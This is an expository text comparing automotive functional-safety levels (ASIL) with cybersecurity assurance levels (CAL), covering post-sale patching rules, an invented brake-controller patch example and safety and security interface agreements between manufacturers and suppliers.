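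The ASILs are in the opposite order. An airbag that fires for no reason is typically rated ASIL D, the highest level, although the airbag controller has a low CAL. The radio has the highest CAL, but a faulty radio rarely hurts anyone, so it would probably be rated QM, which means it has no ASIL.

The first kind of mismatch is limited because ASIL D requires severity S3, which corresponds to a severe impact. If an attack could cause an ASIL D hazard, the CAL is therefore at least 2. A high CAL does not imply a minimum ASIL, because a severe impact may be financial or a loss of privacy, and because an attacker can use a harmless part to reach a dangerous one.

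The physical column is the weakest part of the table. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, point out that it contains the lowest level in each row, regardless of what the attacker finds inside the hardware. A cryptographic key shared by a whole fleet may be readable through an open debug port, yet it gets the same level as a key in a hardened chip. The attacker can buy a spare unit and work on it for months without touching the victim's car. If the key then opens other cars by radio, the security team can list that as a separate threat with its own vector, which raises the CAL. This doesn't help when an owner disables his own car's speed limiter and endangers others.

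### ASIL and CAL point by point

| | ASIL | CAL |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Severity, exposure, controllability | Impact, attack vector |
| What the level demands | Stricter methods, limits on hardware failure rates, independent checks | Broader and deeper development and testing work, independent checks |
| Redundant parts | Engineers may split the level between them | Each part takes the highest CAL among its requirements |
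| Change over time | Changes with the vehicle function or its use | Changes with the architecture or the impact |
| Status | Mandatory under ISO 26262 | Optional |

ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts at ASIL B, or between one at C and one at A. If A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts add up to the original level. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) describes a different approach for CALs. Requirements inherit the CAL of their goal, and engineers develop each component to the highest CAL among its requirements.

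A good reason not to copy the ASIL rule is that redundancy can itself create a vulnerability, as Rosenstatter and Olovsson point out in *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements*. If one of two redundant modules is always on standby, an attacker may be able to make each module treat the other as the active one. Both then stay silent while the attacker sends messages in their place.

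Isolation is the closest equivalent to a split. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS*, ranks three components by how far they are from the internet. The closest is a unit that exchanges messages with other cars, because it connects to other units with direct internet access. The immobilizer is behind a secure gateway but receives data from another network. The seat-occupancy sensor is also behind the gateway and has the lowest risk of the three. The committee's experts wanted companies to be able to account for these differences, but at the end of 2024 they had not decided how isolation should affect a CAL.

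The experts deliberately kept the CAL stable. Lightman (2025), who co-chairs the group developing the concept, says in *Overview of PAS 8475* that it should rest on stable factors instead of the current risk. A supplier can then plan and price the work at the start. A CAL can still change if the car does. For example, an update might let owners open the boot from anywhere with a phone, where before they had to press a button inside the car. An attack on the lock that used to need local access may now have a network vector, and the team has to reassign the CAL.

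Wooderson stresses that ISO/SAE 21434's requirements apply at every CAL, even the lowest, and that the CAL only helps engineers justify how far they went in meeting them.

### Why no formula converts one into the other

Severity is the only input that ASILs and CALs share. For a hazard that can kill, the safety rating can range from QM to ASIL D depending on exposure and controllability, and the CAL can range from 2 to 4 depending on the attack vector. Knowing one level therefore gives very little information about the other.

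Exposure also rests on a different kind of evidence. Engineers can use traffic data to estimate how often people drive on unlit roads, and that frequency changes slowly. If a manufacturer starts selling a car in a country with long winter nights, the exposure rating for a failed headlamp may rise, but an attacker would still get in the same way. Adding a cellular connection to the lamp's controller may raise the CAL without changing how much people drive at night.

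One might try to convert the levels by using attack feasibility in place of exposure. The emergency-braking method in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* does roughly this, so its ASILs can rise when someone publishes an attack tool. Breier and Hou examined attacks on control-unit hardware and found that publication alone can move the feasibility total by up to 16 points, on a scale where the medium band is six points wide.

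For example, suppose an expert with a spare unit and specialized equipment needs up to six months to find a way past a chip's protection. Under the standard's points scheme, this attack scores 17 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 27, so its feasibility is very low. After the expert publishes the procedure, a less skilled attacker needs up to a month with the same equipment. This attack scores 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, so its feasibility is high. If the impact is major, the risk value for the same chip rises from 1 to 4.

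A high ASIL is also poor evidence of security. Some chips for ASIL D functions contain two processor cores that run the same program in lockstep, and a circuit compares their results to catch faults. Breier and Hou cite work showing that attackers can still defeat certified chips of this type by disturbing them, for example with a brief drop in voltage. Equipment for voltage attacks can cost as little as tens of dollars. The comparison circuit protects well against random faults, but an attacker can choose when to cause a fault.

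### IEC 62443 levels and the choice of mechanisms

IEC 62443 bases its security levels on the kind of attacker that a zone of an industrial plant should withstand. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* gives a nation state as the typical attacker for level 4.

A security level therefore describes how strong the protection has to be, and a CAL describes how carefully people have to work. A team could follow every procedure for CAL4 and still build protection that stops only casual attackers, because the specification required nothing stronger. Another team could choose excellent protection and implement it badly. Security levels can also be less stable than CALs. In Schneider Electric's example, engineers choose the level from impact and likelihood, so a moderate impact gets level 1 if an attack is a remote possibility and level 3 if it is likely.

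In 2018, while ISO/SAE 21434 was still in development, Rosenstatter and Olovsson published a study of whether the car industry could adopt something like the IEC 62443 levels. Researchers had already proposed ways to calculate a security level for a car, including EVITA's risk method and the later HEAVENS model. But knowing that a component was at level 3 wasn't enough for a developer to work out what to build. ISO 26262 gives safety engineers more guidance, because it lists recommended methods for each ASIL.

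A similar list for security runs into several difficulties:

- Mechanisms age. Up to 25 years can pass between the design of a security function and the end of the car's life, and in that time someone may break the encryption that the list recommends.
- Other standards can rule a mechanism out. Heavy vehicles use SAE J1939, which fixes the exact content of messages on the internal network, so engineers cannot simply encrypt them.
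- Workshops have to replace parts and change their cryptographic keys, sometimes without an internet connection.
- Very strict guidance can exclude a better solution, while loose guidance makes it hard for a manufacturer to judge a supplier's part.

A single security level is also too coarse, because a component may need strong protection against false messages and none against eavesdropping. IEC 62443 therefore gives each zone a separate level for each of seven groups of requirements. Rosenstatter and Olovsson cite a zone for basic process control that needs level 3 for restricted data flow and availability but level 0 for confidentiality. They recommend a similar list of levels for cars, with the ASIL beside it so that developers can see where safety and security mechanisms might interfere with each other.

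For authenticity, the proposed level 1 might require a component to check new software when someone installs it. Level 3 might require it to check its software every time it starts, and level 4 may also require it to verify the messages it exchanges. A separate list with version numbers would contain the recommended mechanisms, such as particular encryption algorithms, so that experts can update them without changing the levels.

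The proposal is sensible but unfinished, since Rosenstatter and Olovsson left the detailed requirements to future work. The committee behind ISO/SAE 21434 avoided having to set such requirements by making the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) a single grade of rigour. A grade goes out of date more slowly than a list of algorithms, but it gives developers less help in choosing protection.

### ISO/SAE PAS 8475

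In late 2022, the committee returned to the question of strength and began a separate document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a temporary document that a committee can issue more quickly than a full standard. This one develops the CAL further and introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility rating an attack should have after engineers add protection.

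Krzeszewski's slides define three targets for attack feasibility: medium (TAF 1), low (TAF 2) and very low (TAF 3). The forged headlamp request already has medium feasibility, so TAF 1 would leave its risk value at 4. TAF 2 would lower the value to 3, and TAF 3 would lower it to 2.

TAF is also meant for communication between companies. In Lightman's example, a manufacturer orders a component that will go behind a secure gateway. The manufacturer asks for TAF 1 on the component's communication path, and the supplier chooses the protection without seeing the design of the rest of the system. But a TAF can change over time because the feasibility rating can. A component that meets TAF 2 on delivery may no longer meet it a year later, so it would help for the two companies to agree on the date for which the rating has to hold.

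The draft reduces the four CALs to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. According to Lightman, the levels differ in which activities engineers carry out and how deeply, formally and independently they do so. In testing, for example, a team can add breadth with penetration tests or fuzz testing, which feeds a component large amounts of malformed input. It can add depth by deriving test cases more systematically, such as from the limits of each permitted range of values.

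Wooderson also proposes using the three levels to decide who judges the finished security work, and compares this with the safety rule:

| Level | Assessment | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | Not required | – |
| ASIL B | Recommended | Someone other than the author |
| ASIL C | Required | Someone outside the team |
| ASIL D | Required | Someone outside the department |
| CAL1 | Not required | – |
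| CAL2 | Required | Someone outside the team |
| CAL3 | Required | Someone outside the department |

Under this proposal, a safety assessor might never look at the Jeep's radio, but a security assessor from another department would have to.

The draft applies CALs mainly to development and validation. Krzeszewski lists production, incident response and updates among the activities that CALs do not affect. Even the highest CAL therefore gives a company no guidance on how closely to watch for new attacks after the car is on sale.

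Publication of ISO/SAE PAS 8475 has slipped repeatedly. In December 2024, Krzeszewski expected it in October 2025. A year later, in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) expected it in early 2026, with TAF in an annex for information only. The version that ISO and SAE released in July 2026 was still a draft, and in October Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication".

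There is little evidence that companies use CALs. The software company itemis, which sells threat analysis tools, claims in *CAL (Cybersecurity Assurance Level)* that manufacturers increasingly write them into specifications and supplier agreements, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in their use. SAE has published papers on introducing CALs, including *Strategy to adopt ISO/SAE 21434 Cyber security assurance level in the organization* (2022) and *Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (2026). These papers show that some engineers are working with CALs, but not how many companies use them.

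The lack of a common meaning may be holding companies back. Wooderson notes that the levels are hard to define in a way that suits every company in the supply chain. For example, a chip maker can use mathematical proofs to check a circuit, but nobody can do that for a complete car. He suggests a separate profile for each kind of supplier, with its own examples of what a level involves. Until such profiles exist, a manufacturer that asks for CAL3 also has to specify which tests it expects.

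## After release: safety approval that is fixed and security work that continues

A car's safety approval covers one configuration, a specific set of control units each running a specific software version. The approval is based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by tests and analyses, that the car is acceptably safe. Engineers reopen the safety case if the design changes or accidents contradict it. Otherwise it can remain valid until the last car is scrapped.

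Security engineers have to keep revisiting their analysis, because new attacks appear even if the car hasn't changed. A new attack can also undermine the safety case. University of York guidance on PAS 11281, a British code of practice for connected vehicles, lists the validity of safety assumptions among the things security concerns can affect. Suppose a safety case assumes that two speed sensors never give the same wrong reading at once. If somebody finds a way to falsify both readings, the assumption no longer holds, but the safety department may not find out.

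Repairs to safety-related equipment can take years. Johnson's *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020) describes the Aurora vulnerability in power grids, where an attacker closes a generator's breakers while it is out of step with the grid. A US national laboratory described such attacks and countermeasures in 2004, and a test in 2007 destroyed a generator. In 2013, only two suppliers sold a protective device. Johnson names recertification as one reason why such repairs take so long. It may not fully explain the Aurora delay, since she also reports that the people behind the test struggled to convince policymakers that the danger was real.

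### Duties after the sale

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a company to keep monitoring for security problems after production starts. The company collects reports from researchers, suppliers and public databases, and picks out those that could affect its products. For each one, engineers check whether the weakness exists in their design and whether an attacker could exploit it, then decide how to treat the risk. To respond to an incident, the company needs a plan that sets out who does what, whom to inform and when the incident is over. The standard sets no deadlines. SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) states that the standard applies only to systems whose development or modification began after its publication, so it leaves out many older cars.

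Many countries apply the vehicle regulations of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system before it can get a new vehicle type approved. The certificate lasts at most three years. If it expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle types that depend on it may lose their approval. According to Zastrow (2021) of the car maker Stellantis, the requirement applies in the European Union to new vehicle types from 6 July 2022 and to all new registrations from 7 July 2024. For types first approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have developed the type under a certified system may instead show that it gave cybersecurity adequate attention during development.

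Manufacturers' monitoring must be continual, include cars already on the road, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. At least once a year, manufacturers must report what they found and confirm that their protective measures still work. These duties continue through a "post-production phase" that ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation. Manufacturers must deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation sets no specific deadline.

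A companion regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), came into force in January 2021 and requires a certified management system for software updates. For every update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an approved system or anything else the car needs to operate safely. itemis notes that this includes updates made by cable in a workshop. An identification number, the RXSWIN, shows which approved software a car is running. For over-the-air updates, according to Intecs Solutions (2021), the car must also have enough power, install the update safely, restore its functions if the update fails, and tell the user about the update.

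ISO 24089, published in 2023, is the closest standard to Regulation 156, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. The standard covers the company's procedures, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the "campaign", in which the manufacturer sends the package to a group of cars.

Type approval law governs new vehicles, while national registration law governs vehicles people already own. Zastrow pointed out that in 2021 the two did not fit together well enough to handle updates that affect an approval. The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that a new series of amendments may force manufacturers to alter their update systems, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists a May 2026 proposal by five European governments to amend both regulations.

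Industrial controllers come under a different law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. It covers most products with digital elements but excludes cars under EU type approval, medical devices, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have rules of their own. Manufacturers have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as the product will be in use if that is shorter. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

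The Act helps safety engineers by requiring manufacturers, where technically feasible, to supply security updates separately from new features, which keeps each change small. It also does not require automatic updates in industrial settings where they could interfere with operations. A chemical plant can therefore wait for a planned stop to patch a shutdown controller, though the controller stays vulnerable until then.

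### An urgent patch for a brake controller

None of these rules gives a timetable for repairing a safety-rated controller. In an invented example, a car's brake controller has an ASIL D rating and also answers diagnostic messages from workshops. An overlong message can overwrite part of the controller's memory and let the sender run their own code. The car's cellular unit can pass on such messages, so an attacker can do this remotely. The manufacturer has sold 200,000 of these cars.

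| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher privately reports the flaw |
| 4 | Security engineers reproduce the attack and list the affected cars |
| 12 | The manufacturer updates the gateway to block remote diagnostic messages |
| 18 | Programmers finish the corrected brake software |
| 25 | Safety engineers finish analysing the effects of the change |
| 60 | Testing and independent review end |
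| 70 | The approval authority has accepted the change and installation begins |
| 90 | The researcher publishes the details, and 60 per cent of the cars have the update |

The manufacturer's safety engineers assess whether the patch is safe, because ISO 26262 requires them to analyse the impact of any change before they approve it. The patch adds a few lines that check the length of each message. But the programmers also made the diagnostic software restart after a bad message, and the restart takes processor time away from the brakes. An attacker who sent bad messages continuously could delay braking without running any code. The safety engineers have the programmers remove the restart, so the controller just discards the bad message.

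The hazards are the same, so the team keeps the existing hazard analysis. It also keeps the hardware failure rates. The testers rerun the tests of the changed function, measure timing under full load, inject faults into the communication with the brakes, and repeat emergency stops with a complete car. Because of the ASIL D rating, someone from outside the department then reviews the result.

UNECE requires manufacturers to report to the approval authority any modification that affects a vehicle type's cybersecurity performance. Read literally, that includes nearly every security patch. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for a further assessment and test report.

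Safety analysis, testing and review take 42 of the 70 days before installation begins. A car whose owner installs the patch on day 80 has had a reported flaw for 80 days. If the gateway update arrived promptly, the remote route was open for only 12 of them. When the researcher publishes, 80,000 cars still have the old brake software and depend on the gateway alone. Attackers may not need the publication, since they can compare the old and new software to find what the programmers fixed. Owners of the hacked Jeep were even slower to get their repair.

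### Patching quickly or testing fully

The manufacturer could cut the 42 days to 7 and start installation five weeks earlier. Suppose one rushed patch in 50 contains a dangerous fault that full testing would have caught, and the fault would injure as many people as a successful attack. Rushing is then safer only if the chance of a successful attack in those five weeks is above 2 per cent. If the fault would injure ten times as many people as the attack, the threshold is 20 per cent.

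Engineers cannot calculate the chance of an attack, but they can often judge whether it is above or below such a threshold. While the gateway blocks remote messages and no details of the flaw are public, the chance seems to be below 2 per cent. If criminals were already using the flaw and the gateway could not stop them, waiting five weeks would be hard to defend. The manufacturer can also reduce the harm from a bad patch by sending it to 2,000 cars first. This catches common faults, but a fault that appears only in a rare driving situation may not show up until every car has the patch.

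Design decisions made years earlier can make this choice easier. In the example, the diagnostic and braking software share memory and processor time. If the engineers had partitioned the controller, each part would have had its own memory and a guaranteed share of the processor. They would then have had to retest the diagnostic software and the boundary between the partitions, but much less of the braking software. The flaw would also have been less serious, because the intruder would have been confined to the diagnostic partition. These benefits depend on the software that enforces the boundary, since a flaw there would expose both partitions.

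A modular assurance case applies a similar idea to the documents. The engineers write a separate argument for each module and record the guarantees that the modules rely on from each other. One guarantee might be that the diagnostic module uses no more than 2 milliseconds of every 10-millisecond cycle. If a patch to one module keeps all the guarantees, it affects only that module's argument. The restart would have broken the 2-millisecond limit, so the programmers could have caught the problem themselves. But they can't use this method to catch a violation of a guarantee that nobody thought to write down.

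The gateway block was a fallback state, in which the car gives up a function to close off an attack. The manufacturer took eight days to write, check and send it. If the engineers had tested it before the car went on sale, they could have switched it on as soon as they confirmed the flaw on day 4. Workshops would have lost remote diagnosis for a few weeks, which is a minor disruption. For a chemical reactor, the fallback may be to stop production, which is far more disruptive and may be what an attacker wants. AI developers face that kind of disruption when they pause a model's use or testing.

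Of these remedies, prepared fallback states probably help most with an urgent flaw, because they give safety engineers time to finish their tests. Partitions and modular arguments shorten the tests for this patch and every later one.

### Two arguments with links between them

Even a prepared company has to find out which parts of its safety case a new vulnerability affects. Johnson and Kelly (2019) objected in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that existing methods gave engineers no clear way to add new threat information during operation without re-evaluating the entire system. Several major security patches can come out before such a re-evaluation is finished.

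They also rejected a single merged argument. Safety and security work rarely advance at the same pace, and security teams are often too small to attend every safety meeting. Under "independent co-assurance", each team keeps its own process and argument, and the two exchange specified information at synchronisation points. These resemble the interaction points of AQUAS, but Johnson and Kelly add a lasting record of how the two arguments depend on each other. Johnson's thesis sets out the process in five steps:

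1. The teams agree on goals, a dictionary of terms and the synchronisation points. The dictionary may keep different safety and security meanings for the same word.
2. Each team plans its own analyses and notes what information it needs from the other.
3. Each team builds its own argument and connects it to the evidence.
4. The teams link items across the two sides, such as a vulnerability to the hazard it could cause.
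5. When something changes, they update the models and follow the links to see what else it affects.

Johnson demonstrates this on an insulin pump. The claim in the safety argument is that the makers have adequately dealt with commands that deliver too much insulin. A fault tree supports this claim and includes the event that somebody maliciously issues commands. She links this event to the same event in an attack tree, which also shows the defences an attacker has to get past.

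In October 2016, researchers disclosed three flaws in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. It sent unencrypted messages, paired too weakly with its remote control, and accepted recorded messages that an attacker played back. Johnson adds the first two flaws to the attack tree, where they open a path around the defences. The link carries this result to the fault tree and from there to the safety claim, which is no longer supported. Safety engineers can then see which claim is affected without understanding radio protocols.

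This result is useful, but the test was favourable because Johnson already knew about the flaws and the fault tree already contained a malicious event to link them to. Many fault trees list only failures. With such a tree, the engineers would have had to notice the connection themselves, which is the difficult part. The links depend on expert judgement, and nothing alerts the experts if they miss one. As Johnson acknowledges, the model cannot include a flaw that nobody has disclosed.

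The number of links is another difficulty. In a second trial, on a generic infusion pump, Johnson linked a single malware threat to five hazards. At that rate, 50 threats would need 250 links, and somebody has to keep them current. She suggests starting with the most severe hazards. Johnson did find risks that the published guidance had not listed, such as malware cutting the pump off from the central patient records. This loss of data was rated moderate in the hazard list, but she thought it could be major because staff often cannot treat patients without their histories.

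The links also create a security problem. Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can reveal a system's weaknesses to attackers, and a model that connects vulnerabilities to accidents would reveal even more. Their framework therefore includes steps for restricting who sees what, but these restrictions may keep a safety engineer from seeing the link they need.

The framework places synchronisation points in operation as well as development. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues also place them across the whole life cycle, but detail only those for the concept and development phases. Johnson lets each project decide how many points to have and how to handle information. To deal with urgent flaws, a company would have to add meetings triggered by events, as the AQUAS researchers recommended.

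Later work has brought the framework closer to practice. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework(SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) applied it to IEC 61508 and the Common Criteria with a Bayesian belief network, a model that calculates how a change in one probability affects others. In March 2025 a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, based its guidance on the framework. The guidance, *Security Informed Safety* (SISWG, 2025), explains that engineers had principles to follow but little advice on how to structure a joint safety and security argument over a system's whole life.

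When new threat information arrives, the framework helps engineers find the affected claims, but they still have to decide what to do and how fast. In the brake example, good links might have shortened the week that the safety engineers spent analysing the change, but the 35 days of testing and review would have taken just as long.

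## Dividing duties between vehicle manufacturers and suppliers

The engineers who write, test and approve a patch for a brake controller often work for different companies. A car manufacturer buys many of its control units from suppliers, and those suppliers buy chips and software from other firms. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical driver assistance system. A camera and a radar monitor the road, a control unit selects a response, and the brake and engine controllers carry it out. Several suppliers build these units, but the manufacturer is responsible for the whole system.

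Suppose the radar supplier assumes that the brake controller ignores implausible distances, while the brake supplier assumes that the radar never sends any. Both units meet their specifications, yet one false distance can make the car brake hard on an empty motorway. An attacker who can forge radar messages could exploit the same missing check. Nearly all the flaws that Checkoway and colleagues found were in similar places, where one company's code met another's.

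Both automotive standards therefore require a written agreement on who does what. This is called the development interface agreement in ISO 26262 and the cybersecurity interface agreement in ISO/SAE 21434.

### The development interface agreement

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the customer and the supplier are expected to comply with the standard jointly. The rules apply at every level of the supply chain, so a brake supplier also needs an agreement with the firm that writes its software. Before choosing a supplier, the customer has to evaluate whether each candidate can develop something of comparable complexity and ASIL.

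The standard does not prescribe how to split the work. Automotive SPIN (2021) notes that a manufacturer could assign the hazard analysis to a supplier. A supplier of complete braking systems may well know more about brake failures than the manufacturer does, but it knows less about how the rest of the car will react.

Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), a podcast episode for safety engineers, covers the eleven things the agreement must contain. The examples here are invented.

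| Required content | Example for a brake controller |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety managers | Each company names one person |
| 2. Joint tailoring of safety activities | Both agree which analyses the supplier can skip for a circuit it reuses unchanged |
| 3. Activities of each company | The manufacturer does the HARA, and the supplier designs the controller |
| 4. Information and work products to share | The supplier sends test reports but shows its fault trees only on site |
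| 5. Responsibility for each activity | The supplier runs the software tests, and the manufacturer reviews them |
| 6. Target values for hardware faults | The share of dangerous faults that the controller must detect |
| 7. Processes, methods and tools for working together | A shared requirements database |
| 8. Who does the safety validation | The manufacturer tests the brakes in a complete car |
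| 9. Safety assessment of the supplier's work | The supplier hires an outside assessor |
| 10. Plan for the assessment report | The supplier delivers it two months before production |
| 11. Audits at the supplier's premises | The manufacturer's auditor may visit twice |

Tailoring means leaving out or changing an activity, with a justification. The manufacturer and supplier have to do it jointly because an omission or change by one can make its results useless to the other. Point 9 requires them to agree on who will assess the supplier's work, which need not be the manufacturer.

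Many companies reduce the agreement to a table of work products, the documents and other results that ISO 26262 requires, showing who produces each one. According to Applied FuSa, such a table covers at most six of the eleven points. It lacks the hardware targets and the tools for working together, and it assigns documents instead of activities. For example, the supplier may be responsible for the hardware fault analysis, but the table does not show who calculates how often the car's power supply fails, a figure the analysis needs. The podcast gives no figures on how common these gaps are. *The Development Interface Agreement playbook*, from the consultancy LHP, lists some similar failings that auditors find, including independent checks that nobody is responsible for and no working procedure for updating the agreement.

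Timing also causes trouble, because a supplier cannot derive its safety requirements until the manufacturer has delivered the safety goals, and each company has its own schedule. Frese and colleagues, whose employers include Ford's German company and an engineering institute, suggest that the agreement also specify when each document is due and how complete it must be by then. They report success in pilot projects on chassis electronics and driver assistance, but give no measurements.

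### The cybersecurity interface agreement

The security agreement has much the same structure. *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, Wilson's (2022) article for the self-driving car company Motional, lists the agreement's contents as contact details, activities and responsibilities, tailoring, work products, information to share, milestones, and the period the agreement covers.

Companies usually record the responsibilities in a table with one letter for each company and activity. The letters come from the abbreviation RASIC:

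- R (responsible): does the work.
- A (accountable): answers for the result.
- S (supporting): helps with the work.
- I (informed): receives the results and decisions.
- C (consulted): gives advice.

In a penetration test of the brake controller, the supplier might have an R, the manufacturer an A, and the maker of the gateway an S for providing test messages. Two companies can both have an R, as in Wilson's example of training, where the supplier trains its own staff on the component and the customer trains its staff to use it properly in the vehicle.

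Companies can interpret the letters differently. The agreement recommended in *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), from the German car industry association VDA, defines A as approving the other company's work, but A can also be read as "accountable". A manager can be accountable for a test without reading the report, so if a manufacturer and a supplier use different definitions, each may expect the other to check it.

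VDA recommends that the manufacturer be responsible for the threat analysis (TARA). The supplier makes a generic threat analysis of its own component and uses it to check the manufacturer's. This makes sense because the supplier knows the component's weak points and the manufacturer knows what the component will be connected to. For many documents, the supplier hands over only a summary and lets the customer read the full version on site. This protects trade secrets but slows down a customer who urgently needs to trace a new flaw. An AI developer may similarly restrict what outside testers can see.

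The agreement also covers the years after delivery. VDA gives both companies a part in choosing which sources to monitor, deciding what counts as an incident, analysing vulnerabilities and recording how they dealt with them. According to Medam (2026), in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*, the agreement is the only route that ISO/SAE 21434 defines for exchanging vulnerability information between companies, yet the standard does not set out what they must exchange. Medam proposes six items as a minimum:

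- warnings before a flaw becomes public
- the supplier's list of software components
- evidence that someone is exploiting a flaw
- the content of any report the supplier makes to the authorities
- joint decisions on whether a flaw affects the car and who acts
- the date on which support ends.

The proposal is untested, but a contract matters because the law doesn't require manufacturers to share everything their customers may need. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up a list of software components but not to give it to their customers.

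An agreement does not cover products whose makers have no contract with the car manufacturer. Of the 75 products connected with road vehicles that Medam classified, 26 could affect a vehicle but came from outside companies that no manufacturer's risk assessment covered. Another example, not included in that count, is the MiCODUS MV720, a GPS tracker that can cut off a car's fuel remotely and had a fixed master password. The car manufacturer may not know that an owner has fitted one, and none of the rules Medam reviewed requires the tracker's maker to tell the manufacturer about a flaw.

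### A brake controller under two agreements

Safety and security departments may negotiate their agreements with the same supplier separately. In this invented example, the two agreements for a brake controller are each reasonable alone, but they conflict when someone finds a flaw in a car already on sale.

| Matter | Safety agreement | Security agreement | Entry to put in both |
|---|---|---|---|
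| Starting a patch | Only after the manufacturer approves a change request, which takes 20 days | As soon as the supplier confirms the flaw | The supplier starts at once, and the manufacturer approves the change before release |
| Checking the patch's effect on braking | Supplier, until production starts | No entry | Supplier R, manufacturer's safety manager A, until security support ends |
| Delivering the patch | After all safety tests | Within 30 days | Within 60 days; the manufacturer blocks the attack at the gateway meanwhile |

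The safety and security agreements have contradictory entries for starting a patch. The supplier breaks the safety agreement if it starts at once, but waiting for approval breaks the security agreement and leaves only 10 of the 30 days.

Neither agreement makes anyone responsible for the check on braking once production has started, so a fault like the restart that delayed braking in the earlier patch example could reach the road. ISO requires the companies to agree on responsibilities for operation and service, so the safety agreement is incomplete, but someone who reads only the security agreement has no reason to notice the omission.

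The 30-day deadline was unrealistic because the patch in the earlier example took 56 days to write, analyse, test and review. A supplier could meet it only by skipping tests. The gateway block makes the longer deadline acceptable. The manufacturer has to arrange the block because the gateway comes from another supplier.

A shared annex on changes after delivery, signed by both companies' safety and security managers, would be easier to keep consistent than two separate lists.

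### Components developed out of context

Many suppliers develop a component before they know who will buy it. Under ISO 26262, such a component is a safety element out of context. ISO lists operating systems, software libraries and communication software as off-the-shelf examples. The supplier writes down assumptions about how customers will use the component and designs it to match. The customer then has to check that the assumptions hold in its own product.

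Suppose a chip maker assumes that an external circuit will restart its chip within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding, but the brake supplier's circuit takes 50 milliseconds. The brake supplier can fit a faster circuit or show that the brakes remain safe without the chip for 50 milliseconds. It cannot rely on the chip's ASIL D rating alone, because that rating depends on a restart within 10 milliseconds.

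The chip maker may also assume that only trusted devices can send messages to the chip. This might be true when the brake supplier checks it but false two years later, after the manufacturer adds a cellular unit to the same network. The chip maker probably won't hear about the change, and the brake supplier may not either. The manufacturer therefore needs to know the assumptions too, and recheck them whenever it changes the network. The security environment of IEC TR 63069 has the same weakness, since engineers rely on protection that somebody else has to maintain.

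ISO 26262 exempts off-the-shelf components developed in this way from its rules on interface agreements. This is practical for a chip maker with hundreds of customers, but a customer with a safety question may have no named safety manager to call. For security, ISO/SAE 21434 requires further work if an off-the-shelf component's documentation is insufficient. Medam points out that a list of software components may name only the top-level packages and omit a vulnerable library inside one of them. The customer may have to analyse the finished program to find the library.

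*Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) reports that manufacturers cannot treat the safety-critical components they buy as black boxes. To build the safety argument for the whole car, manufacturers need to see each component's design, safety requirements and safety case, and fitting these documents together takes considerable effort.

### Evidence on how companies communicate

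The most detailed evidence comes from *Organisation and communication problems in automotive requirements engineering* (Liebel, Tichy and colleagues, 2016), a study led by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They interviewed 15 people in 14 sessions at a Swedish-based manufacturer and an Austrian supplier, then tested their findings with a questionnaire. The study covers product requirements in general, not safety or security specifically, but interface agreements depend on the same communication channels.

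Interviewees at the manufacturer said their contracts required official change requests even for clarifications, which discouraged informal contact. Manufacturers also withheld details from subcontractors to protect their intellectual property, so engineers could receive a part's specification without knowing how the part should work with its surroundings. A brake supplier, for example, would then struggle to check its assumptions.

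Insufficient communication came up in six of the eight interviews at the manufacturer but only one of the six at the supplier. This category includes communication inside a company, so the supplier's low count does not show that suppliers are content with their customers. Unclear responsibilities came up in ten of the fourteen interviews.

The questionnaire received 31 usable responses. The researchers first asked an open question about key problems, before mentioning communication or the organisation's structure, and the answers showed no visible pattern. When asked directly, 72 per cent agreed that key problems lie in communication, and 61 per cent that they lie in the organisation's structure. The percentages therefore show that respondents recognise these problems, but not that they consider them the worst. The sample was also narrow: 23 respondents worked in Sweden, 16 worked on infotainment,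 and 5 had already taken part in the interviews.

Two respondents described a remedy in which the supplier mirrors the manufacturer's organisation, so that each engineer has a counterpart. One of them added that this adds a lot of overhead.

Formal channels are slow partly because they rely on documents. According to *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, when a manufacturer changes its requirements, the supplier receives a new document, updates its own database by hand and works out what the change affects. Unlike a telephone call, however, a change request leaves a record that the safety case can use. A supplier could report an urgent vulnerability by telephone and file the formal request afterwards, if the agreement allows it.

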